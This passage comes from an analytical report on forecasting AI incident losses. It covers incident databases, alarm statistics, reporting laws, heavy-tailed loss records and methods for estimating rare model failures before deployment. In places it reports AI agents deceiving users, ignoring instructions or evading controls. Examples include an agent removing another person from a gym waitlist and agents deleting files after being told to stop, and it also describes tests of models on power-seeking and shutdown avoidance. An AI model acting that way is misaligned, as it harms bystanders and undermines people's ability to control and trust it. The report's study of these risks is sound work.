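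Abraham and colleagues think that experts who read the reports can do better than an algorithm that counts them. Using only the AIID, the researchers picked out Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. These were real turning points, but the researchers already knew what had happened afterwards when they picked them. A fairer test would give a panel only the reports available at the time and ask its members to predict what would happen next.

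### Deepfakes: a break found afterwards

For deepfakes, the same study found a lasting change in the number of incidents not explained by exposure or media attention, and this change seems to come before the surge in incidents. The analysis covered 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the popularity of eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, and media attention from Google searches for "deepfake". They used a regression to predict monthly incidents from these two measures, then looked for lasting changes in what it left unexplained.

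The estimated break was in March 2022. Raw counts stayed near zero for the rest of that year and surged in 2023, but the adjusted series was already higher, and it stayed 0.43 standard deviations above its average for all 43 remaining months.

An analyst working in March 2022 could not have detected this break. The regression used data up to September 2025, including the surge, so the adjusted value for March 2022 depends partly on what happened later. The search for breaks also needs later months to tell a lasting change from a brief one. Abraham and colleagues got the same result when they varied their assumptions, such as how quickly old software loses its influence, but every version used the full series.

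Researchers could test whether the method gives warning by rerunning it for each month since 2017, using only the reports that the AIID held at that time. They would note when it first raised an alarm about the surge and how many false alarms came before. That alarm might come in late 2022, in time to be useful, or only once the surge was obvious.

The proposed cause is doubtful too. Abraham and colleagues link the break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appear to date from 2023. There is also no mandatory record of deepfakes to check the date against. Such a record does exist for self-driving cars, and there the same kind of search in AIID data missed three of the five changes.

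Detecting a break late can still improve a forecast if the change lasts. An insurer who recognised the break in 2023 could have stopped relying on the quiet years before 2022 and assumed a higher λ for 2024 and 2025. This would have helped the insurer forecast the losses that accumulated steadily after the change, but not the change itself.

### How long an alarm takes

A cumulative-sum alarm is a standard way to detect a change as data arrive. The analyst chooses a normal rate of incidents, λ₀, and a higher rate worth detecting, λ₁. A score starts at zero, rises by ln(λ₁/λ₀) with each incident and falls by λ₁ − λ₀ per unit of time, but never drops below zero. It measures, in log-likelihood units, how much better the higher rate fits the recent data than the normal rate does. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a set level, such as 5.

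Suppose incidents rise from 2 to 4 a month. Each incident adds 0.69 to the score and each month subtracts 2, so the score climbs by about 0.77 a month on average. The typical delay before the alarm is roughly

$$\frac{5}{\lambda_1 \ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_0) - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)}$$

which is about 6.5 months. If the rate stayed at 2 a month, false alarms would come less than once in 20 years on average.

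If severe incidents rose from 0.1 to 0.2 a year, the same formula would give a delay of about 130 years. Both alarms need about 26 incidents to detect a doubling, and severe incidents take far longer to reach that number. Lowering the alarm level from 5 to 2 would still leave a delay of several decades and would cause more false alarms. Only a much larger increase would be detected quickly. If severe incidents rose tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 a year, an alarm designed for that increase would take about 3.6 years and four incidents.

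With real data, these delays would be longer because incidents take time to be reported. In the self-driving data, reporting took 170 days on average, so an alarm that should take 6.5 months would take about a year. For deepfakes since 2021, the median reporting time was one day.

The calculation also assumes that incidents arrive independently, which would make the variance of the monthly count equal to its mean. Abraham and colleagues found a variance more than 12 times the mean in their deepfake data, partly because the rate changed greatly. If incidents also arrive in clusters, an alarm set at 5 will sound too often, and raising the level to prevent this will lengthen the delay.

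Editors can also set off the alarm when they add entries to the database. If an analyst counted incidents by the date they were added, the 15 entries about Kosovo would raise the score by more than 10 units, twice the alarm level. Counting them by the date of the event would spread them over most of a year, but some would be added too late to contribute to a timely alarm.

### What the law counts

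Mandatory reports could provide better data than the news, but the laws that require them mostly treat each incident separately. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the four kinds of event that qualify. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count if either leads to injury or death. The other two are harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

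The law's limits apply only to single incidents, so ten unrelated failures that each destroyed $200 million of property would do $2 billion of damage without any reaching the $1 billion limit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition of a critical safety incident.

The European Union's AI Act has no comparable dollar limit. It defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other cases. Because many smaller losses would qualify, these reports could eventually form a record for estimating X(t). But reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities, while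 those about the most capable general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues, who describe the rules as of May 2026, found no duty to combine or publish the reports. No other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports at that time.

Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, and applied them to ten real cases. One criterion requires incidents with the same root cause to be assessed together, so that small harms that add up are not missed. The EU already requires banks and insurers to do this for computer failures.

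Grouping incidents mattered for the large number of non-consensual deepfakes made with Grok and for psychological harm from chatbots, because each harm looked minor on its own. OpenAI had estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A pattern across that many people is harder to dismiss than a single conversation, which rarely reveals whether the person would have come to harm without the chatbot.

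Gomez and colleagues report that the framework escalated both cases once it had grouped them. But escalation at that step requires a severity of 4, which neither case reached in any category. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have been based on a judgement about the overall harm rather than on the scale.

Grouping by root cause would catch a common shock, but it would not add up unrelated losses, even though these bring an insurer just as close to its limit. It also works badly for continuous harm. If 500,000 people are at risk every week, the criteria are met every week, so the alarm stays on and cannot show when the situation gets worse. Gomez and colleagues propose an alarm for abnormal changes, which would avoid this problem, but they acknowledge that there are too few recorded incidents to establish a normal level and that the conversation data belong mainly to the companies.

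Most of these rules also apply only after harm has occurred. When one huge loss crosses a threshold, a report 15 days later helps with the response but can't serve as a warning. The main exception is California's clause on deceptive models, which requires a report even if no one has been hurt.

### Near misses

Near misses, in which an AI system fails dangerously but does little or no harm, are far more common than severe losses, so a change in their rate shows up much sooner. In one case that Gomez and colleagues studied, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was rated 2 or 3, but criminals with the same access could have done harm rated 4 or 5.

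The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, counts cases in which AI systems deceive users or ignore their instructions. It recorded 158 cases in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). In one case, an agent trying to get its user into a gym class removed another member from the waiting list. Most cases did no serious harm, as Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* reports.

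At 158 cases a month, the cumulative-sum alarm would detect a doubling in two or three days, but the cause would be harder to identify. The observatory relies on posts on the social network X, mostly by programmers. The number of cases could double because models became less obedient, because more programmers started using agents, or because such stories became popular.

To forecast severe losses from near misses, an analyst also needs to know how often a near miss becomes a severe loss. If one case in 5,000 did, then at 158 cases a month a severe loss would occur about every two and a half years. Estimating that ratio to within about 45% would take around 20 severe losses, or half a century of data. The ratio could also change during that time. For example, if developers fixed the common, harmless failures first, there would be fewer near misses but the same risk of a severe loss.

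Near misses are still useful for finding causes. If several agents delete files after being told to stop, a developer can fix the fault without knowing what share of such failures would end in disaster. Near misses can also reveal a change, such as a new model evading controls that contained the previous one, and prompt an investigation well before there are enough severe losses to analyse.

AI companies hold most of the information about incidents. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of at least that many incidents at OpenAI and other companies. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm. Even inside a company, automated monitoring misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

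Aviation and other hazardous industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for doing so in AI, and the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are usually the first to see a hazard and have the least incentive to report it. Trout and colleagues propose that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology run a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on NASA's system for aviation, alongside mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. If companies also reported how much people used each system, analysts could tell whether a rise in near misses came from a more dangerous model or from heavier use.

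## Loss records from cyberattacks, finance and conflict

An analyst who can't estimate a tail index from AI incidents could borrow one from a hazard with a longer record. Published fits range from about 0.5 for deaths in wars to 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks. If those values applied to AI losses above $1 million, the chance that such a loss exceeds $1 billion would be about 400 times higher under the lower value than under the higher one. The analyst therefore has to check how good each fit is and whether AI resembles the hazard it describes.

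Most of these studies report the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher than the tail index α. A published exponent of 1.74 therefore means α = 0.74, and an analyst who mistakes 1.74 for α will treat an infinite mean as finite.

To test a fit, researchers usually measure the largest gap between the observed distribution and the fitted curve, known as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. They then simulate many records from the fitted curve. The p-value is the share of simulated records with a gap at least as large as the observed one. A high p-value means that the curve is plausible, though other curves may be too. A p-value below 0.1, the conventional threshold in this field, counts against the curve.

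### Cyber events that hit many firms

Only 24 known cyber events in about 30 years have cost the world economy $800 million or more, which is too few for a reliable statistical fit. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) added smaller events of the same kind in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each hit at least two firms. The data also covered four events that cost over $1 billion, including the breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit and the faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike.

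Insurance payments have limits and deductibles, so Henderson and colleagues measured each event's size by the number of firms that filed claims, adjusted for the number of claims in their data for each year. The best-fitting power law has a tail index of 0.74 and a p-value of 0.52. With about 150 events, the standard error would be at least 0.06. A lognormal distribution and a power law with a cut-off both fitted slightly better, but not significantly, so an infinite mean is plausible but not established.

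From these fits, they estimate that an event 100 times the size of MOVEit would happen every 206 years on average. They estimate that it would cost $100 billion to $250 billion and consider this manageable, since five natural disasters in the past 20 years each cost over $100 billion. But the 206-year estimate has a standard deviation of 621 years. It also makes such events look too rare, because they refitted the curve to 10,000 resampled versions of the data and averaged the waiting times instead of the probabilities. Suppose two fits are equally plausible, one with such an event every 20 years and the other every 400. The average waiting time is 210 years, but the average probability, which a forecaster needs, is 2.6% a year, or once in 38 years.

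With the single best tail index instead, and their estimate of one MOVEit-sized event every 4.2 years, a $100 billion event would happen about once every 76 years if MOVEit cost $2 billion, or once every 127 years if it cost $1 billion. They use both cost figures.

All these estimates assume that losses grow in proportion to the number of victims. If ten times as many victims meant only five times the loss, the tail index in dollars would be about 1.06 and the mean would be finite. The four most expensive events were all among the ten with the most victims, so the two measures are related. But CrowdStrike, the most expensive, ranked third by victims, and four events are too few to establish how losses grow with the number of victims.

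The forecast also doesn't fit the longer record. The fits imply about one event ten times the size of MOVEit in 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, nine such events happened between 1998 and 2026, and the chance of that at the implied rate is about one in a million. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses in that record came from 1998 to 2004. The forecast may therefore still hold for today, but the concentration of losses also suggests that the process changed within a few years. A forecast for the next two centuries assumes that it won't change again.

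### Cryptocurrency thefts

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 705 cryptocurrency losses from 2016 to 2026. They studied the 601 technical exploits in which an emergency measure, such as freezing funds, could have helped. These exploits cost $9.6 billion, and fewer than 50 of them account for about 80% of that total. The ten collapses that Elem and Talmon excluded, including that of the exchange FTX, cost $61.8 billion, so the choice of which losses to count affects the total far more than any detail of the statistical fit.

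The paper reports a power law with an exponent of about 1.33 and cites a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with p < 0.001 as confirmation. If the p-value has its usual meaning, the test rejects the power law. The largest gap between the data and the fitted curve is 15 percentage points. If the curve were right, fewer than one in a thousand samples of 601 losses would show a gap as large as 8 points.

It's also unclear whether 1.33 is the tail index or the exponent of the density, in which case the tail index is 0.33. The concentration of losses doesn't settle this. If a Pareto distribution with α = 1.33 applied to all 601 losses, the top 50 would typically make up about half the total. With α = 0.33, they would make up practically all of it. The losses are very unequal, but the record doesn't provide a tail index that can be applied elsewhere with confidence.

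### What the Binance theft changed

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The previous record was the $1.5 billion taken from the exchange Bybit in 2025, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). Adding this theft to Elem and Talmon's 601 exploits would raise the ten-year total from $9.6 billion to $15.9 billion and the average loss from $16 million to $26 million.

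The estimated tail index would change less, because the Hill estimator uses logarithms. If 50 losses above $40 million had given an estimate of 1.33, adding the Binance loss would lower it to 1.20 and double the estimated chance that a loss above $40 million reaches $6.3 billion, from about 1 in 840 to 1 in 420. A record four times the previous one does not require a new explanation either. For Pareto losses, the largest is at least r times the second-largest with probability r^(−α), which is 15% here if α is 1.33.

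The size of the loss depends on whose losses are counted and when. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November. If Binance recovers all of that, the final loss will be about $3.5 billion. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses, so a record of harm to customers might show almost no loss.

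The attackers used AI in one step of the attack. In June, an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September, they used a fake job interview to get another employee to download a coding assignment that contained malware. On 20 October, they used that employee's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' devices. One of those devices had permission to deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy software there and start the theft.

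Security executive Ori Segal notes that the fake recruiter, infected software, reused credentials and overly broad permissions required no language model, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*. The hackers also seem to have automated their laundering, as Yaffe-Bellany and Volz report in *Cyber Heist*, but ordinary scripts can do that. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the attackers could have reached the two devices without the AI tool. AI could therefore have added anywhere from zero to the full $6.3 billion in losses.

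An early count of AI incidents would have left out this theft. The day after it happened, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported no evidence of AI use. Binance described the role of its AI tool four days later. When a few losses dominate the total, a single correction like this can change the estimate substantially.

### Operational losses at banks

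Banks lose money through fraud, lawsuits, failed computer systems and human error, which regulators call operational risk. A survey that began in 2002 gathered more than 47,000 of these losses from 89 banks, according to *The Modelling of Operational Risk*. It divided them into eight business lines and seven types of event, which makes 56 combinations with an average of about 840 losses each. A tail index estimated from the largest 5% of 840 losses would use only 42 of them. If the estimate were 1, its 95% interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.3. So even this large record might not be enough to tell whether losses in a given combination have a finite mean, and if any combination has an infinite mean, the bank's total expected loss is infinite too.

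*Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) uses examples and simulations to examine what infinite-mean loss models imply for banks. It discusses diversification, the practice of combining unrelated risks to make the total safer, which can make the total riskier when losses have an infinite mean.

Under the single big jump principle, the total of n independent losses exceeds a very high level about n times as often as one loss does. A bank therefore needs about n^(1/α) times the capital required for one loss to keep the same small chance of failure. With ten business lines and α = 1.5, it needs 4.6 times as much, which is less than half of what the ten would need separately. With α = 0.74, it needs 22 times as much, which is more than double that separate total. An insurer of AI systems whose losses had α = 0.74 would need more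 capital per customer as it added customers, even if their losses were independent. Limiting the payout on each policy would restore some of the benefit of pooling.

### An attack the size of 9/11

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York, more than five times as many as the next-largest attack on record. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 to find out whether such an event should have been considered extremely unlikely. For attacks that killed at least ten people, the paper estimated a tail index of 1.4, with a standard error of 0.1 and a p-value of 0.40.

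After removing 9/11 from the data, they drew random attacks from the rest, with replacement, until they had a record of the original length. They then fitted a tail to that record and calculated the chance of at least one attack as deadly as 9/11. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the probabilities, which takes uncertainty about α into account much as a predictive probability does.

The power law gives a 30% chance of such an attack over the 40 years, or 35% if the cut-off is also re-estimated in each repetition. A Weibull distribution gives 19% and a lognormal gives 11%. The data weren't sufficient to distinguish between these distributions, but under all three, 9/11 was not extremely unlikely.

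The often-cited range of 11% to 35% still understates the uncertainty. When Clauset and Woodard fitted each type of weapon separately and combined the results, the probability rose to 56%. Attacks in which the attackers and victims came from different countries made up only 12% of the record but had a tail index of 0.93, low enough for an infinite mean. Pooling records can hide a small category with a much heavier tail, as could happen if an analyst combined thousands of deepfakes with a few failures of AI agents.

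The forecast for 2012 to 2021 depended mostly on the number of attacks. The three distributions gave a 19% to 46% chance of another attack as deadly as 9/11 if there were 2,000 attacks a year, but only 4% to 12% if there were 400. No attack that deadly happened in those years, which hardly tests the method because it is compatible with all of these figures. According to Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, other statisticians questioned how best to model such rare events and whether terrorist attacks are independent. Clauset and Woodard accept that the process is unlikely to stay constant in the long run.

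### How long a peace has to last

Few wars between major powers have broken out since 1945, and many scholars believe that the risk of large wars has fallen. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested this with 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law with a tail index of 0.53 (standard error 0.07, goodness-of-fit p = 0.78). A power law with an index below 1 has an infinite mean. The true mean must be finite because the world's population is, but the record doesn't show where the tail ends.

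Clauset calls a war large if it is among the deadliest quarter of wars, which means at least 26,625 battle deaths. Such wars began every 6.2 years on average until 1939 and every 12.8 years afterwards. In 62% of the histories he simulated with constant risk, a 64-year period somewhere in the record was at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. For the years after 1939 specifically, a constant rate would produce five or fewer large wars about 15% of the time, so the lower rate since then is still not strong evidence that the risk changed.

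The post-war pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before it became statistically significant. Having no large wars after 2003 would shorten that by only a few decades. Clauset allows that the risk may still have declined moderately. If severe AI incidents are also rare, a few years without one will be weak evidence that new safeguards work.

### Borrowing a distribution for AI

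Carpenter and colleagues point out that even the simplest formula for cumulative AI losses requires a distribution of loss sizes. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes starting with a "lookalike", a distribution from a comparable process without AI, and revising it as AI data arrive.

One version adds a heavy tail. If an AI-controlled robot replaces a conventional machine in a warehouse, the analyst keeps the machine's distribution, F₀, for ordinary days and assumes a small probability ε of an extreme failure:

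$$F_{\text{AI}}(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,F_0(x) + \varepsilon\,F_{\text{extreme}}(x)$$

Experts choose ε and the shape of the extreme part. In the other version, the analyst first gives the AI system the same distribution as whatever it replaces, then refits that distribution to new data and switches to a heavier-tailed one if it fails a goodness-of-fit test.

Perrier illustrates the idea by simulating a delivery business. In one simulation, using AI at all three stages reduces the chance of a bad result from 17% to 5%, but the average of the worst 5% of results worsens from 50 to 63. In another, which links the stages differently and sets a different limit for a bad result, the chance rises from 4% to 11%. Perrier assumed the parameters, including the heavy tails, so these numbers aren't evidence about AI. One assumption also defeats its purpose, because the "extreme" forecasting errors average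 3.7 percentage points, which is smaller than the average of about 8 for ordinary errors.

Revising the tail would also take much longer than revising the rest of the distribution. Suppose the AI system fails disastrously on 2% of days, and the analyst starts with a distribution that contains no such failures. After 1,000 days, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would usually not reject that distribution, because the failures shift the curve by only 2 percentage points and rejection requires a gap of about 4 points. The Anderson-Darling test, which Perrier also suggests, gives more weight to the tail. But if disasters happen on one day in 10,000, collecting 20 of them takes about 550 years, and until then the estimate of the tail depends mostly on the experts' guesses.

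The choice of lookalike is therefore crucial. The table applies each tail index to AI losses above $1 million.

| Source of the tail index | α | Chance that one loss exceeds $1 billion | Chance that at least one of 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | 0.53 | 1 in 39 | 93% |
| Cyber events | 0.74 | 1 in 166 | 45% |
| Cryptocurrency exploits, if 1.33 is the tail index | 1.33 | 1 in 9,800 | 1.0% |
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.6% |

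An analyst can combine a borrowed index with AI loss data by treating it as a small number of additional observations. Suppose 20 AI losses give an estimated index of 1.5, and the borrowed index counts as ten more losses. The predictive probability that the next loss above $1 million exceeds $1 billion is then about 1 in 960 with the cyber index and 1 in 6,100 with the terrorism index. With 200 AI losses, the two results would differ by a factor of only about 1.5. The borrowed index therefore affects the result most when there are too few AI losses to check whether it fits.

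### Which features of AI carry over

The most useful lesson from the cyber record for AI is how shared suppliers spread harm. The MOVEit and CrowdStrike incidents each harmed many firms through one product, and a faulty AI model could do the same. Henderson and colleagues count each event once, however many firms it hit, so their tail index already includes shocks that hit many firms at once. But if most AI deployments rely on a few model providers, a fault at one of them could reach an unusually large share of customers. The largest AI losses might then depend on the providers' market shares instead of following a power law.

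Patterns in these loss records can still apply to AI, despite its fast-growing use, if growth changes only the number of losses and not their relative sizes. This seems to have been true of terrorism. Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mainly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8%. For AI, an analyst could take losses above $1 million and check whether the share above $10 million stays as stable. This check needs a lot of data. With 100 losses in each of two periods, an increase in the share from 10% to 20% would be statistically significant only about half the time.

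These records are least useful for predicting how losses will change as AI capabilities change. Clauset and Woodard report that attacks with unconventional weapons have heavier-tailed losses than attacks with guns, knives and explosives, so an old record can be misleading once attackers gain new kinds of weapons. AI developers add capabilities every few months, and a record that ends before a new capability appears contains no losses from it. Even the cyber record may be out of date, because its claims end in 2024, more than a year before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities.

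## Experiments: forecasting rare failures of AI models before deployment

An unreleased model has no loss records. Its developer can test it, but a typical safety test uses hundreds or thousands of queries, while popular models answer billions a day. If 1,000 test queries produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would mean three million failures in every billion queries.

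Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate failure rates too low to observe directly. The best-known forecasts usually come within a factor of ten of the actual rate, if the queries in deployment resemble those in the test. Because they estimate how often a model will fail, they help with estimating λ, the rate at which losses arrive, but not Z, the size of each loss.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

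A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this randomness to get more information from each test query. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour being tested for. If a tester looks at one response per query, a query with p = 0.1% and one with p = 0.000001% will almost certainly both seem safe. A tester who knows p can tell that the first is 100,000 times as likely to produce the behaviour.

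A developer can calculate p for a specific response without waiting for the model to produce it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the successive words in the response gives the probability of the whole response.

Jones and colleagues first convert each p to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

A p of 10^(−8) gives a score of −2.9, a p of 10^(−6) gives −2.6, and a p of 50% gives 0.37. The scale has no upper limit, so an extrapolated score always converts back to a probability below 1. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest test scores:

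$$\ln P(\psi > s) = as + b$$

Here a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The method assumes that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries would score above the i-th highest of the m test queries. Setting P(ψ > s) to 1/n and solving for s gives the forecast of the highest score among n queries. Fitting the line amounts to fitting a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ fixed at zero, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate the shape of the tail from ten points. Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method, because the highest of many such scores approximately follows a Gumbel distribution.

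Along the line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 10^(−6), the tenth-highest is 10^(−8), and the other eight fit the line between them. About one query in 1,000 reaches the first level and one in 100 reaches the second, so a tenfold increase in rarity shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The exponent for the riskiest query would then shrink to 4.5 at 10,000 queries and about 3.4 at 100,000.

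| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 12 |

The same line gives the total number of failures. If users send a billion queries and get one response to each, the model fails about 30 times. Testing one response to each of the developer's 1,000 queries would have had a 0.003% chance of revealing any failure. More than 95% of the 30 failures come from kinds of query rarer than one in 1,000, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the extrapolated part of the line.

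Even if the line is exactly right, chance limits how precise the forecast can be, because the riskiest of a million queries might be a one-in-300,000 query or a one-in-20-million query. In the example, the riskiest query's elicitation probability would fall between 0.12% and 1.8% in 90% of deployments.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They had one model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics. For most experiments they measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training, which date from 2024 and are several generations old.

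In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts fell within one order of magnitude of the true risk. A broader test of the riskiest query used 100 to 1,000 test queries and 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries, and 72% of those forecasts were within one order of magnitude. The mean error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to −ln p for all the test queries, had a mean error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250.

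The simpler method also underestimated the risk, the more dangerous error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. More data barely improved the simpler method, because most queries are harmless and provide little information about the riskiest ones. Using ten times as many test queries cut the Gumbel-tail method's typical error from a factor of about 100 to about 20.

The Gumbel-tail and log-normal forecasts differed more in accuracy when predicting how many queries would exceed a fixed level of risk that no test query had reached. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by a factor of about 6 on average, and the log-normal forecasts by a factor of several thousand. A small error in the estimated height of the tail causes a large error in the predicted number of queries above a given level.

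Two further experiments were closer to real use. In one, Jones and colleagues sampled hundreds of responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any response that contained a key piece of the harmful information. The forecasts were right three times out of four about whether the riskiest query would produce such a response more than half the time. In the other, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by about 15% on average. However, a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does when it can act.

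Whether a forecaster should prefer to err high or low depends on which error does more harm. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared estimators on very small models, for events with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). When they penalised both kinds of error about equally, the less biased estimator usually did better. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, one that tended to overestimate could do better. An insurer with little capital would probably choose the estimator that tends to overestimate, while a developer deciding which alarms to investigate might choose the less biased one.

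None of these tests went beyond a few hundred thousand queries. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion means extrapolating over six orders of magnitude, and Jones and colleagues checked at most three, though they suggest that forecasting for billions requires "only slightly more extrapolation". The further the line is extended, the more any bend in the tail would throw off the forecast.

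### Rare kinds of input that the test misses

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors of the Gumbel-tail method come from. For the highest score in deployment, they show that

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} \approx T + C - G$$

T is noise from using only a few test scores. Apart from its scale, it has the same distribution for every model. With ten scores it makes forecasts slightly too high on average, because the riskiest test query is usually a little rarer than the method assumes.

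C comes from curvature. The forecast is too low if the tail of the scores is heavier than exponential, because the actual scores then rise above the line, and too high if the tail is lighter.

G appears when the deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that the test lacks. Suppose 0.32% of inputs are of this kind. A test of 44 inputs has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line is fitted only to ordinary inputs, and the forecast can be far too low. A better fitting method won't help if the ordinary inputs carry no information about the rare ones. Forecasts of cumulative losses have the same problem when a short record contains no common shock.

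Schwarzer and Niekum tested this on real users' prompts, using ones that a public collection of chatbot conversations marks as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no consistent trend by model size.

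This test was severe because it used only 44 prompts to make each forecast, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used, and because the figures are for the deployment size at which each model's forecast was least accurate. The error can change direction with larger tests. In simulations with a similar score on one of the models, forecasts for a set of prompts ten times the size of the test were too low on average when the test had 1,000 prompts and too high when it had 25,000. An insurer therefore can't correct the forecasts by multiplying them all by a fixed safety factor.

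### Training a model so that its failures are predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set. They use the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. A model could become more predictable by failing more often, so they block any adjustment that works by raising a risk score. When they left this safeguard out and kept the split fixed, the highest chance of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

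They tested this on a small language model instructed never to reveal a password, and on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. On new passwords, training cut the squared error about 60-fold, and the typical error fell from a factor of about 57 to about 1.8. Training the model only to leak less cut the squared error less than sixfold.

For the simulated agent, the new method achieved a 14-fold reduction, while ordinary training to perform the task better achieved a 15-fold reduction. The new method did better only after Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected the forecasts with a formula fitted to the training data, which raised its reduction to 52-fold and that of ordinary training to 26-fold. The evidence that training for predictability works better than training for safety therefore comes mainly from the password experiment.

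Even there, the method reduced the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. Accurately forecasting a failure that unlikely has little practical value. A version of the training that changes the model as little as possible is a better test of whether predictability is useful in itself. This version reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts.

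Training can also make the risk score misleading. In the first runs on toxic prompts, the forecasts improved, but the models stopped giving usable answers and mostly produced asterisks. A model could also learn to leak the password later in its reply, in a part the score doesn't cover. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by reading 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained version in none.

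The method has to be trained on a large set of scored inputs of the right kinds, and nobody has tried it on a model with more than 8 billion parameters. It might suit a company that often has to approve new uses of the same model from small tests.

### Measuring the risk of a single query

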